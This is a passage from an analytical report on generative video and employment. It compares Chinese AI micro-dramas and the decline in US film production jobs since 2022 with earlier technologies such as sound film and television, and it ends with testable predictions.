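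The business already depended on releasing many dramas in the hope that a few would succeed. A cheap failure did little harm, and producers could quickly see from viewing data which stories to continue. ByteDance also owned the model, a large library of novels and two of the main apps, so it could show AI dramas to a huge audience without persuading a broadcaster or cinema chain to take them.

AI saves the most money on scenes that are expensive to film, such as battles and flying immortals. Wang Huan found that he could still shoot a family quarrel in a village with real actors for less than 50,000 yuan, and Zhoutu moved towards such stories. But unlike a wedding video, neither kind of drama has to record a real event, so no client needs a camera operator present.

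Longer productions have been harder. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, promoted as China's first AI feature film for cinemas, took only 1.8 million yuan in its first 20 days. Inconsistent faces, shifting backgrounds and gaps in the plot are more noticeable over a full-length story. China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026) reports that AI-generated performers are spreading into advertising, where videos are also short. Makers of conventional series have also come under pressure, according to Caixin's Chinese-language report *550,000 Micro-Dramas Released in 2026, Over 94% Made with AI* (2026). Xu Peng attributes this to investors moving their money to AI micro-dramas. Television crews would then lose work even if no model could yet make a good television series.

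## Film and television production in the United States, 2022 to 2026

Film and television production in the United States lost more than a third of its payroll jobs between October 2022 and February 2026. Chinese film crews lost work within months of Seedance 2.0's release, but most of the American decline came before AI models could make video good enough for professional use. Strikes, the end of a streaming boom and filming abroad probably explain most of the American decline, although AI may have kept some jobs from coming back.

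### When the jobs disappeared

The figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), which uses a monthly survey of employers. The survey excludes the self-employed.

| Month | Jobs in film and video production | Change since the previous row | Events since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 289,100 | | |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | −37,300 | Streaming companies cut spending |
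| October 2023 | 204,100 | −47,700 | Writers and actors strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | +28,700 | Strikes end; OpenAI previews its video model Sora |
| December 2024 | 200,600 | −32,200 | Sora opens to the public at the end of the period |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | −15,400 | Video models improve and spread |

More than a third of the net job loss came before either strike began. Writers struck from May to September 2023 and actors from July to November. Many jobs returned afterwards, but employment was falling again by the spring of 2024.

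By December 2024, when Sora became available to the public, 85% of the total fall had happened. Sora's clips were silent. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which also generated speech and sound effects, and only 8% of the fall came after that.

Even these small shares are uncertain, because the monthly estimates fluctuate. Employment was 200,200 in January 2026, almost the same as in December 2024, and the February figure is preliminary. Average employment for December to February fell by about 7,500, or 4%, from the winter of 2024–25 to the winter of 2025–26.

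Counting the self-employed makes the decline smaller but does not change its timing. FRED's *Employment for Information*, an index that includes them and also covers cinemas, fell by 16% from 2022 to 2025, and more than 90% of that drop had happened by 2024. Payroll jobs in production and cinemas together fell by about 21% over the same three years, so some people who lost payroll jobs may have become self-employed.

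The latest figures cover a wider group of industries that includes cinemas and music recording. That group lost 3,600 jobs in June 2026 (Manfredi, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*, 2026) but has been fairly steady since, with 330,400 jobs in July (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*) and 331,700 in November (Inquisitr, *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%*, 2026). Cinema employment had barely changed for more than three years before that, so production has probably not fallen much further since the summer.

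Unemployment figures for the same group look much worse. The rate rose from 7.9% in July to 19.3% in October, even though employers reported more jobs that month. These figures come from the household survey, so a single month may be a fluke, but the rise could also reflect lost freelance work that the employers' count misses.

### The end of the streaming boom

Production employment reached an unusual peak in October 2022, 18% above the 244,800 people employed in February 2020, just before the pandemic. It rose as streaming companies competed for subscribers by ordering more programmes. After Netflix lost subscribers in early 2022, investors began to demand profits instead of growth. The number of scripted series released in the United States fell from 599 in 2022 to 516 in 2023, according to the television network FX.

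By February 2026, employment was 24% below its level in early 2020, before the boom. A return to that earlier level would account for about 43% of the jobs lost since the peak. The loss of the other 60,000 or so jobs needs a different explanation.

### Filming abroad

American studios have also moved production to countries with lower costs and generous tax incentives. Several Hollywood unions commissioned a report on this, which the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* summarised in October 2026:

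| Major American studios | Earlier share | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| Films shot at least partly in the US | 66% | 54% |
| Television episodes shot at least partly in the US | 96% | 70% |
| Film cast and crew who worked on those films | 72% | 43% |
| Television cast and crew who worked on those episodes | 86% | 58% |

The US share of film cast and crew fell much more than the US share of films, so the productions that left must have been larger than average. If studios' worldwide hiring had stayed constant, the number of people working on productions shot at least partly in the US would have fallen by 40% for films and 33% for television episodes. Declines of that size could account for the whole drop in American production jobs.

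The foundation's summary does not date the earlier figures, so some of the shift may have happened before 2022. The figures also count everyone who worked on a film with any American shooting, including crew hired abroad. The unions want government action to keep production in the country, which gives them a reason to stress production moving abroad over other causes.

Los Angeles has lost jobs at about the same rate as the country as a whole. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) cites a county analysis that found a 36% fall in entertainment employment since 2022 and a 52% fall in the production of films for cinemas between 2019 and 2025. If the work had simply moved from Los Angeles to Georgia or New York, national employment would have held up much better.

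The strikes hit California especially hard. The state's film and video jobs fell from 166,900 in 2022 to 126,500 in 2023, then were almost unchanged at 126,400 in 2024, according to FRED's *All Employees*.

California has since expanded its tax incentive for filming, but on-location shooting in Los Angeles fell 4.8% in the third quarter of 2026. Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*, reports that production spending was also falling internationally. Competition from other countries therefore cannot be the only reason for the continuing decline.

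### How much AI could explain

If AI video could only have eliminated production jobs after the public got access to Sora in December 2024, it caused at most 15% of the fall in employment since October 2022. Its actual share should be lower, because the causes that were already reducing employment continued after Sora's release.

AI could have had an effect earlier if companies changed their plans in anticipation of it. In February 2024 the film-maker Tyler Perry halted an $800 million expansion of his Atlanta studio after he saw what Sora could do. AI may also have prevented a recovery. Production jobs had passed their pre-pandemic level by the summer of 2021, but they have not recovered from the strikes, and comparing dates cannot show how many people studios would have rehired without AI.

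A rise in productivity in 2026 would not be clear evidence of automation either, because similar gains came before video models were in general use. Output per hour in film and sound recording rose by 21% in 2023 and 6.7% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A likely reason is that the industry kept earning money from films and series it had already made while it employed fewer people to make new ones.

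In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, Politano (2026) counts more than 200,000 jobs lost across American creative industries in four years, about 50,000 of them in the past year. Comparable losses had occurred only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Politano considers AI's share of the losses extremely hard to prove, partly because media companies keep quiet about using it. They fear a public backlash, and admitting to AI use could weaken their copyright, since American law protects only human authorship.

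Some news reports link job losses in film to AI without evidence. People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* links AI to the loss of 6,700 film and sound jobs in Los Angeles County in the year to May 2026. The job figure comes from the state, but the link to AI rests on film-makers who said it had cut the cost of animation by up to 90%. The article does not connect any of the lost jobs to those film-makers' projects.

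### A forecast of 118,500 disrupted jobs

The best-known forecast for the industry is CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024), which the Animation Guild and other artists' groups commissioned. The consultancy surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries between 17 November and 22 December 2023. It combined their expectations with earlier research on which tasks generative AI could affect, and forecast that AI would disrupt 203,800 payroll jobs in the United States by 2026. Film, television and animation accounted for 118,500 of these, or 21.4% of the 555,000 jobs it counted in those industries.

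A job counts as "disrupted" if AI affects enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. This includes cases where a studio merges two sound-editing positions and dismisses one person, as well as cases where it turns an existing job into a new one without dismissing anybody.

About a third of the film and television managers expected AI to displace sound editors and 3D modellers within three years. About a quarter named compositors, who combine separately made images into one shot, and 15% named storyboard artists, illustrators and animators. Across all six industries, 35% of managers expected firms to use AI to create realistic synthetic actors.

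Some answers about the present are hard to believe. Three-quarters of respondents said AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs in their division, but only a quarter of firms had an AI programme in place, so at least half the respondents must have reported effects on jobs at firms without one. Some may have been thinking of informal use by staff, and others may have attributed job cuts to AI when they had another cause.

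With 2026 nearly over, CVL's forecast looks far too high if "disrupted" means lost. Production employment fell by 42,600 between December 2023 and February 2026, from all causes. CVL defines film and television more broadly than the bureau defines production, so the job totals are not directly comparable. Production lost 19% of its jobs, close to the 21.4% that CVL forecast, but the forecast would be right only if AI had caused nearly all of that loss.

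The total for all six industries has the same problem. Politano's count of 200,000 lost jobs is about as large as CVL's forecast, but the count covers four years instead of three and includes losses from every cause, among them two strikes that began before CVL's survey.

Nobody can check the forecast if "disrupted" includes any job that AI has substantially changed, because no official survey counts such jobs and CVL did not specify how many tasks had to change. CVL's survey is more useful as a record of what managers intended in late 2023, when nearly two-thirds expected AI to help consolidate or replace job titles in their division within three years.

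### How studios and advertisers use AI video

Public examples from 2025 fall mostly into two groups: single effects shots in conventional productions, and short advertisements made entirely with AI.

In July 2025 Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that the Argentine series *El Eternauta* contained the company's first finished footage made with generative AI, a sequence of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. He said the team had completed it ten times faster than with conventional effects tools, and that the series could not have afforded the shot otherwise. If so, the shot took no work from effects artists, although a producer with a larger budget could use the same method to replace work it would otherwise have paid artists to do.

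Amazon's biblical drama *House of David* used more than 350 AI-generated shots in its second season. Large battles and ancient cities are expensive to film because they need extras, costumes, sets and months of effects work. AI affects all of this work, but the principal actors still perform on camera.

Advertisers can replace an entire shoot with generated video. In June 2025 the betting company Kalshi ran a commercial during the NBA Finals that the film-maker PJ Accetturo made with Veo 3 for about $2,000. Accetturo said he worked alone for two or three days and generated 300 to 400 clips to get 15 he could use. A conventional version would have employed a cast and crew, but few companies would have paid to film so many strange scenes, so the commercial may not have replaced a shoot of the same size.

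About 100 people worked on Coca-Cola's 2025 Christmas advertisement, which the company said was similar to the number on a conventional production. Five of them were specialists who generated and refined more than 70,000 clips. The work took about a month instead of a year. A team of similar size working for less time is paid for fewer days, and the people who generate clips are not the camera operators and lighting technicians who would have worked on a shoot.

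A more recent survey suggests that AI has spread through post-production but not through filming. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) includes answers from 1,433 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026. Among American video creators, including hobbyists, 48.6% made substantial use of generative AI for visual effects. Among professionals, only 13.3% used AI when filming, and 8.3% made substantial use of it to plan camera and lighting set-ups. The survey included only 403 American professionals across all creative fields, so the figures for video are imprecise.

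Camera crews can lose work to AI without using it themselves. If a client replaces a shoot with generated clips, the crew loses that job and has no AI use to report from it. A survey of working professionals also misses people who have left the trade.

Adobe's interviews suggest that clients set different limits for different jobs. One art director could use AI to mock up an advertisement but not to generate people in the final version. A director of commercials had to prepare pitches in two or three days and wanted AI to relieve that pressure. Several people were making fewer social media posts because clients now produced their own. This resembles the loss of typesetting work to office staff, and as in that case, the work clients now do themselves will not appear in job figures for video.

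### What union contracts protect

Hollywood's unions signed contracts in 2023 and 2024 that restrict how studios may use AI but do not guarantee any amount of work. The writers' 2023 contract ran until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June 2026, so both applied for most of the period in which video models became usable. The main crew contract runs until 31 July 2027.

| Contract | Main terms on AI |
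|---|---|
| Writers Guild of America, 2023 | AI cannot be credited as a writer, and its text cannot reduce a writer's credit. Studios must tell writers if material they supply came from AI, and cannot require them to use it. |
| SAG-AFTRA (actors), 2023 | Studios need an actor's consent to create and use a digital replica. They must notify the union and let it bargain before a fully synthetic performer takes a human's role. |
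| IATSE (crew), 2024 | Work done with AI remains union work. Studios cannot make employees write AI instructions if doing so would displace another covered employee. |

The actors' contract is most specific about replicas of real people. If a studio scans an actor during a production and uses the replica in further scenes, it must pay for the days the actor would have worked. The studio also cannot use replicas of extras to avoid hiring the minimum number the contract requires. Chinese extras who sold permanent rights to their faces for a day's pay did not have these protections.

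If a synthetic performer is not based on a particular person, the contract gives the union only notice and a chance to negotiate, not a veto. The crew contract similarly covers an employee whom a studio asks to operate AI on a union production, but does not stop the studio from planning fewer shooting days because AI will supply the crowd scenes.

Many jobs are also outside these contracts. Most effects artists work for non-union companies, often in other countries, and a lone film-maker who generates a commercial has no crew for a contract to cover. The typesetters' union had the same weakness, because customers could have their type set elsewhere. Unions represented 17.8% of employees in film and sound recording in 2022 and 12.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those figures include cinema staff, so coverage in production alone may be higher, and the samples are small.

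### Signs of growing demand

Two companies have published evidence that demand for creative workers is rising. One of them, Upwork, reported that freelancers on its marketplace earned 329% more from AI video generation and editing than a year earlier. Upwork takes a share of freelancers' earnings, and it benefits if people believe AI skills pay well.

A 329% increase means earnings rose to about 4.3 times their previous level, but its importance depends on the starting point. If AI video had made up 2% of all video earnings on the site, it would have grown to 8.6% of the old total, and a 7% fall in earnings from other video work would have cancelled the gain. Some of the growth may also come from editors who relabelled their services when they began to use AI. The figure is good evidence that clients pay people to operate video models, but it doesn't show that video freelancers as a group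 earn more.

Adobe, which sells editing software and AI tools to creative workers, reports that job postings for creative professionals rose 8%, from roughly 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. But the two counts used different sources. The first used postings from Indeed, Behance and Dribbble. After Indeed changed its policy, Adobe used data from Revelio Labs, a workforce analytics company, for the second. The switch alone, or normal seasonal hiring, could easily explain an 8% difference.

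Most of the reported increase was in jobs that asked for AI skills. Their share of postings rose from 10% to 15%, which implies about 650 more such postings and 150 more of all other kinds. Video editor jobs made up about a tenth of the postings that required AI skills in April, or roughly 170. Larger employers asked for these skills more than twice as often as small businesses (18% versus 8%).

Adobe acknowledges that a job posting is not a hire and that six months of data cannot establish a trend. The rise in postings is hard to reconcile with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, in which the number of film and video editors fell by 11.3% in the year to May 2025. Both could be right because the periods do not overlap, but the survey is the better measure of employment.

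Adobe also estimates that 12 million Americans are training to enter creative work within two years, about three times the number of current professionals and students of creative subjects combined. Adobe based the estimate on the share of people who passed a survey's screening questions, and many will never look for a creative job. Even if only one in twenty did, 600,000 newcomers would compete for work in occupations where Adobe found 800 extra postings.

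## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of these cases, people bought more of a product once it became cheaper, but the workers who had made it lost jobs or income. People in other occupations, newcomers or the customers themselves took over the remaining work. Workers did best when extra output still required their labour, as it did for video editors until 2016.

Generative video can replace performers, which desktop publishing, digital cameras and online stock photography did not do. Chinese micro-dramas did replace performers, but the evidence on them covers less than a year. Two older changes can be studied over a longer period: sound film, which replaced the musicians who played in cinemas, and television, which gave some entertainers a far larger audience.

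### Cinema musicians after sound film

Most American cinemas employed one to seven musicians to accompany silent films, and a few of the grandest had orchestras of 50 to 75. From 1926, a studio could record the music once, and every cinema with the right equipment could play it with the picture. The equipment cost $9,000 to $15,000, while a 15-piece orchestra could cost nearly $50,000 a year, according to Local 802 AFM's *Musicians vs the Talkies*. A cinema that replaced an orchestra of that size could therefore recover the cost of the equipment in two to four months.

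At the start of 1929, 1,300 American cinemas had sound equipment. Two years later 13,128 did, about 60% of the total, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931). Over roughly the same period, the number of musicians working in theatres halved, from 19,780 in 1928–29 to 9,795 in 1930–31.

These counts come from the musicians' union, which collected 2% of its members' earnings for a defence fund. They miss the earliest dismissals, because some cinemas had already converted to sound by 1928, and they include losses caused by the Depression. To separate the effects of sound from those of the Depression, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) surveyed Washington, where it believed the Depression had done less damage than in other cities of that size. It found that the city's cinemas had cut their permanent musicians from 193 to 72.

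| Washington cinemas | Musicians before | Musicians after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White audiences, films and live shows | 78 | 61 | −22% |
| White audiences, large downtown, films only | 58 | 8 | −86% |
| White audiences, other films-only cinemas | 34 | 1 | −97% |
| Black audiences | 23 | 2 | −91% |

Recorded music could accompany a film but not a live act, so musicians who played for live acts were much more likely to keep their jobs than others in the same city. This protection was temporary. As the Depression deepened, cinema managers around the country cut the live acts to save money and dismissed the musicians with them.

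About a year later, the bureau tried to trace 101 of the dismissed Washington musicians. Only 11 had full-time work in music, while 19 had part-time work in music, 21 had changed occupation, 22 had no job and 20 had left the city. The bureau could not trace the other eight. One organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher at $10 a week and earned another $15 by doing the theatre's advertising. Another, a widow with two children, went from $42.50 a week to $16 in a department store.

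Sound film improved the position of projectionists. The Washington cinemas for white audiences employed 69 licensed projectionists and 34 assistants before sound, and 107 licensed projectionists after it. The former assistants' pay rose from about $15 a week to at least $40. Theatre chains claimed that cinemas nationwide hired more new projectionists than they dismissed musicians. That is doubtful, because the Washington cinemas added only four people, and the projectionists' union, which also included stagehands and studio mechanics, grew by only about 7,700 members between 1926 and 1931.

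New work in recording and radio replaced only about a tenth of the theatre jobs musicians had lost. About 400 musicians in New York and Hollywood recorded the music for cinemas across the country, according to the Auckland Star's *Talkie Victims* (1930). The union's president estimated that another 500 to 600 made a living from radio.

National occupation figures did not show the loss. The Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation and Industry Statistics, 1930 and 1940* lists 165,044 musicians and music teachers in 1930, 27% more than in 1920. But the census counted people under their usual occupation even if they were out of work.

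Hanssen's *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?* (2020) found that the switch to sound ended the careers of many minor film actors as well as stars. An earlier version of the study, which covers nearly 10,000 actors from 1920 to 1940, estimates that the risk of a career ending was 30% to 50% lower in the silent era, but only 10% lower once sound was established, than during the transition. Even so, the number of actors cast in feature films rose substantially. Film-makers still needed actors for every new film, whereas cinemas no longer needed musicians for every showing.

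A new medium can displace performers even if it cannot imitate them, as cinema displaced stage performers. The United States had nearly 1,000 vaudeville (variety) theatres in 1922 but only one major one by 1931. Owners had turned the others into cinemas, which offered cheaper entertainment.

### Television and entertainers' incomes

Early American television stations mostly broadcast live local shows. A new station gave a local entertainer an audience many times larger than the few hundred people who would see a performance in person.

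*Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) uses the gradual spread of television stations as a natural experiment. It applies difference-in-differences to census data from 1940 to 1970, comparing actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers across 722 local labour markets.

A local station roughly doubled the share of entertainers whose pay put them in the top 1% of all American earners, from about 4% to 8%. The number between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, but the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no change. Jobs paying between the 25th and 90th percentiles became scarcer, and the share of low-paid entertainers rose.

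In places that could receive a television signal, the number of working entertainers fell by about 13%, with a margin of error from about 1% to 22%. This result is less certain than the increase at the top.

Koenig checked his results against places that had been next in line for a station in 1948, when the government stopped licensing stations for four years because it had found an error in its model of signal interference. Entertainers' pay showed no similar change in those places, so local economic growth is unlikely to explain the results.

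The effect on local stars also disappeared after videotape arrived in 1956 and let stations show recorded national programmes. The organist Korla Pandit had been a favourite on a Los Angeles station but failed to become a national star. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at mall openings.

Bessen found little evidence of such star effects in his study of computers. Koenig's study is better suited to detecting them, because television mainly changed the size of an entertainer's audience, while computers changed many kinds of work at once.

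Television and sound film brought human performances to more people, so performers were still needed and could be paid well. But a video model can generate a performance without a performer. Koenig's evidence is therefore a better reason to expect harm to ordinary performers than large gains for stars. He told the American Economic Association that these effects occur only where two mediocre performers cannot replace one very good one. Famous actors mattered less in micro-dramas than in traditional television, so producers had less reason to keep paying them.

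### The cases side by side

The table leaves out American film and television since 2022, because strikes, the end of the streaming boom and filming abroad explain most of the job losses there.

| Case | Cost removed | Who lost work | Who gained work | Typical pay | Spread of pay | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound film | Live music at each showing | Cinema musicians | Projectionists, film actors, a few studio musicians | Many displaced musicians earned less | Not measured | About 3 years |
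| Television | Limits on audience size | Ordinary local entertainers | Local television stars | Fewer mid-paid jobs | Widened sharply while stations filmed locally | Up to a decade |
| Desktop publishing | Retyping and pasting up pages | Typesetters, prepress workers | Designers, editors, office staff; desktop publishers for a time | Fell for prepress workers, flat for designers | Narrowed for prepress workers | About 20 years |
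| Digital cameras | Film and developing | Photo lab workers, some news photographers | Self-employed photographers | Flat for employees, unknown for freelancers | Rose, then returned to its 2002 level | About 5 years for half of photofinishing jobs |
| Online stock photos | Agency fees and individual licensing | Established stock photographers | Amateurs and other newcomers | Average income per seller fell | Very uneven, trend unknown | 10 to 15 years |
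| Cheap video | Expensive cameras and editing suites | Camera operators at television stations | Reporters who film, video editors | Rose for employed editors and camera operators | Widened for editors, then narrowed again | About a decade |
| Image generators | Drawing or photographing each picture | Artists working without AI, some freelancers | Newcomers using AI, some commissioned artists | Lower on Upwork, steady nationally to 2024 | Not measured for illustrators | Months to two years |
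| AI micro-dramas | Actors, crews and sets | Actors, extras, film crews | Small AI production teams | Day rates fell, often by half | Unclear | Months |

Television is the only case with good evidence that the technology itself made pay much more unequal. That effect was local, and it ended when videotape replaced local filming. The other pay records mostly cover employees who kept their jobs.

Change came fastest when employers could buy a replacement for the work and almost nobody had to learn a craft. A cinema owner needed only a new sound system to replace live musicians. Desktop publishing took longer, partly because thousands of designers and office workers had to learn layout.

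### What separates displacement from augmentation

Two conditions best explain how the cases differ: whether the tool covers a whole job, and whether new demand requires the same workers. Self-service, competition from amateurs and the need to be present in person help explain the exceptions. These explanations are tentative because eight cases are too few for a statistical test and the outcomes were already known.

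The cases differ in how much of a job the technology replaced. Typesetters and photo lab workers lost nearly all their tasks, and both occupations collapsed. Digital cameras replaced only the handling of film, and editing software sped up only part of an editor's work. Neither photography nor editing lost jobs over the long run. Even a small remaining task can sustain employment if demand grows enough. Bessen reports that machines automated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the 19th century, while the number of weaving jobs increased.

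Camera operators at television stations are an exception. Lighter cameras let reporters do the filming themselves. Desktop publishers also lost their work to colleagues who had learned the same software. Automating one task can therefore eliminate a job if the difficulty of that task had kept other people from doing the work.

Self-service removes the most paid work when customers can get an acceptable result quickly and a poor result does them little harm. Designers and office staff stopped sending pages to typesetters, and families stopped taking film to labs. But couples still hire wedding photographers even though every guest has a phone, and Chinese customers ordered more character drawings after they could run a leaked image model at home. Companies that bought cheap video equipment often hired an editor to use it.

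The cases differ in whether new uses for the extra output helped the original workers. Editors gained when streaming services ordered more series, film actors gained when studios made more sound films, and commissioned artists in China received more orders. In other cases, demand grew without helping the original workers. People took far more digital photographs, but those pictures needed no developing. Stock sites sold more pictures, but the number of sellers and pictures on offer grew much faster. New uses protect an occupation only if they need its labour and newcomers do not take most of the work.

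The cases also differ in whether amateurs can sell in the same market as professionals. In stock photography, the clearest example, average income per seller fell as hundreds of thousands of people joined. Small teams making AI dramas for clients also had to cut their prices within months as competitors arrived. On the Chinese commissioning site, however, established artists kept nearly all the work in the first months after the image model leaked. Typesetters and cinema musicians lost their jobs with hardly any competition from amateurs. Open entry therefore predicts lower income per seller better than it predicts fewer people in an occupation.

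Portrait studios, whose photographers had to be present, kept far more of their jobs than photo labs did. News photographers also had to be present, but a bystander with a phone could often replace them. Cinema musicians are a clearer exception, because they had to be in the building only until recorded music could replace them. Having to be present protects a worker's job more reliably when the customer wants a record of a real event or cares who is performing.

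### Does the analogy hold for generative video?

One objection to comparing these cases with generative video is that video models take over conception and performance as well as execution. Layout software put type where a designer wanted it, whereas a video model can produce a face, a gesture, the lighting and the camera movement from a short description. Other software can draft the script.

Sound film could replace live performers long before AI, but it still needed a recorded performance. A generated scene may need no work from actors, extras or film crews, so generative video differs most from earlier cases for them. It differs less for directors, writers and editors, because people still decide what to make, reject bad clips and join the good ones together, though each production may need fewer people to do this.

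Video models also keep improving, so they may learn the tasks that displaced workers move into. Similarly, some typesetters became desktop publishers, then lost that work as layout programs became easier to use. But desktop publishing software remained a tool for making pages. A general video model can improve at acting, effects and camera movement at the same time, which leaves fewer related jobs to move to.

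Past predictions of complete automation give some reason for caution. Bessen notes that researchers in 2013 judged 37 occupations, including accounting, to be fully automatable with the technology of the time, yet automation had eliminated none of them by 2016. In a 2022 article, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found little evidence that job losses had accelerated or broken with earlier trends in occupations that other writers had called vulnerable to robots and AI. Both studies came before video models were good enough to replace a film shoot, so they are weak evidence against this objection. Retraining for the next task is probably a less secure plan than it was for typesetters.

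Another difference is that AI models are trained on workers' own output. Recorded music is a partial precedent, because recordings by a few hundred musicians replaced thousands of live players. Stock photographers' old pictures also compete with their new ones. But studios hired musicians to make recordings, and stock photographers receive a royalty when a picture sells. A company can train a model on many people's work and then use it to produce something new without hiring any of them.

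This difference matters most for bargaining and compensation. In 1942 the musicians' union stopped its members from making recordings, and it eventually forced companies to pay into funds for displaced musicians. An artist who withholds new work from an AI company has less power if the company already has enough older work. The historical cases can still help explain which jobs disappear, but they are a poor guide to whether displaced workers will share in the gains.

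Generative video may also spread faster than the earlier technologies. The micro-drama industry changed within months, while desktop publishing took about two decades to eliminate most typesetting jobs. Slower change lets some workers retire and gives others time to retrain, and it gave the typesetters' union time to negotiate job guarantees and pensions. Cinema musicians in St. Louis who went on strike in 1927 won seven weeks' full pay, according to Local 802 AFM.

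Most of the older cases unfolded slowly, but sound film was an exception. The number of cinemas with sound grew tenfold in two years, even though they had to buy and install equipment. Generative video needs no new equipment in cinemas or homes, so it could also spread quickly, although long films and productions with famous actors may change more slowly than micro-dramas.

The comparison is most useful for working out which jobs are at risk and whether new demand will need the same workers, and much less useful for predicting how quickly jobs will disappear or how long a new speciality will last. For actors and crews on productions that AI can generate in full, cinema musicians are a closer precedent than photographers or graphic designers. Portrait photographers remain a better guide for people who film weddings and other real events.

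## Predictions for generative video and how to test them

The seven predictions in this table are this report's own inferences from the earlier cases, not those of the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the researchers who studied those cases. The confidence column gives a rough judgement of how likely each result is to meet the threshold. A result between the threshold and the refuting result would leave the prediction unsettled.

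| Prediction | Latest baseline | Threshold | Refuting result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jobs made up of replaceable tasks shrink first | 19,970 special effects artists and animators; 25,610 editors (May 2025) | Under 15,000 animators in May 2029, and a smaller percentage loss among editors | 18,000 or more animators, or a larger percentage loss among editors | 55% |
| 2. "AI video" becomes a speciality, then merges into other jobs | US job ads with such titles in 2026 (no count yet) | Ads at least double by 2030, then fall to half their peak or less by 2034 | No doubling by 2030, or ads still above 80% of their peak in 2034 | 60% |
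| 3. Makers multiply and hits become rarer | 0.47% of new AI dramas on Douyin passed 100 million plays (first half of 2026) | Under 0.3% in the first half of 2028 | 0.47% or more | 60% |
| 4. Producers and directors take over execution | 83 producers and directors per 100 editors and camera operators (May 2025) | At least 100 in May 2029 | 83 or fewer | 60% |
| 5. Filming of real people and events holds up longer | 38% of employed camera operators worked outside film, television and online media (May 2023) | Over 50% in May 2029 | 38% or less | 55% |
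| 6. Self-employment replaces staff jobs | 29% of editors and camera operators, about 23,000 people (2024) | At least 35%, and more than 23,000 people, in 2029 | 29% or less | 50% |
| 7. Work disappears faster than in most older cases | 4,016 micro-drama crews in Hengdian (2025) | Under 2,400 in 2027 | 3,200 or more | 55% |

The May 2025 counts come from Adobe for editors and animators, Wagedex for camera operators and the Bureau of Labor Statistics for producers and directors.

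Several tests use the May 2029 employer survey figures because they will be the first based entirely on data collected since February 2026, when ByteDance released Seedance 2.0. The bureau should publish them in spring 2030.

### 1. Jobs made up of replaceable tasks will shrink first

Typesetting and photo lab work collapsed because new tools took over nearly every task. In video, the jobs most like them include storyboarding, character rigging (building the movable skeleton of an animated figure) and cleaning up finished shots. People Matters lists all three among work AI is replacing. None has its own official job category, so the closest measure is the number of special effects artists and animators. Editors make a useful comparison because someone still has to choose and join the shots a model generates.

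Recent data do not yet support this prediction. Animators' median pay rose 17.4% after inflation between 2015 and 2025, according to Adobe, while the number of editors fell 11.3% in the year to May 2025. The employer survey also leaves out most animators. The bureau's 2024 total, which includes the self-employed, was 57,100, so freelancers could lose a lot of work before the survey showed any decline.

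Hiring will probably fall before employment does. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 companies that employ 38% of American programmers. A year after companies adopted an AI coding assistant, they were hiring 29% fewer technical workers per quarter, but their total technical staff had not changed. The slowdown was concentrated in junior jobs that consisted mostly of coding. If video follows the same path, job ads for storyboard artists and riggers will drop first, and steady employment in 2027 would be weak evidence for or against the prediction.

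### 2. "AI video" will become a speciality, then merge into other jobs

People who specialise in generating video will probably follow the same path as desktop publishers, whose jobs multiplied and then largely disappeared once designers and editors learned the software.

Nobody has published a count of job ads for "AI video" specialists, but researchers could make one from archived ads. They would need to use the same archive throughout, because switching archives can change the count even when demand hasn't changed.

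The count of specialist job ads needs to be read alongside the share of ordinary editing and marketing job ads that ask for video-generation skills. If specialist ads fall while that share rises, other workers have taken over the specialists' work. If both fall, employers want less of the work.

Employers often adapt existing jobs to AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) analysed 9.4 million American job ads from January 2021 to June 2025. From the third quarter of 2023, the ads contained fewer tasks that AI could speed up. Hiring for a different mix of jobs accounted for 52% of that decline, and changes to tasks within the same kinds of job for 39.5%. Employers who can rewrite an editor's job have less reason to create a separate AI job, so that speciality could peak early or stay small.

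The evidence from 2026 fits the growth phase. Earnings from AI video work on Upwork more than quadrupled in a year, and Chinese studios hired "card-pullers" to generate clips over and over. It is too early to tell whether other occupations will absorb this work.

### 3. Makers will multiply, typical income will fall and hits will become rarer

On stock photo sites, the number of contributors and pictures eventually grew much faster than sales, and average earnings fell. AI micro-dramas appear to be following the same path more quickly. In its report, described by Xinhua, the Beijing industry association acknowledged that AI had raised output, lowered the share of breakout hits and intensified competition.

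The test in the table is fair only if at least 200,000 AI dramas appear on Douyin in the first half of 2028, compared with 221,900 in the first half of 2026. China's regulator wants to hold the number of AI dramas steady. If it instead forced a large cut, the remaining titles could have a better chance of success for reasons unrelated to competition.

The prediction about income needs a separate test because hit rates do not measure it. A freelance platform could calculate the median annual earnings of people who sell AI video, after computing costs. After adjusting for inflation, the median will probably be lower in 2028 than in 2026 (70% confidence). Prices for commissioned AI dramas fell by about 80% or more within months in 2026.

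Two precedents lead to conflicting predictions for video made to order. If it follows stock photography, newcomers will win much of the work and established makers will earn less. If it follows Mihuashi, the Chinese commissioning site, established makers will keep nearly all the orders and total spending will rise.

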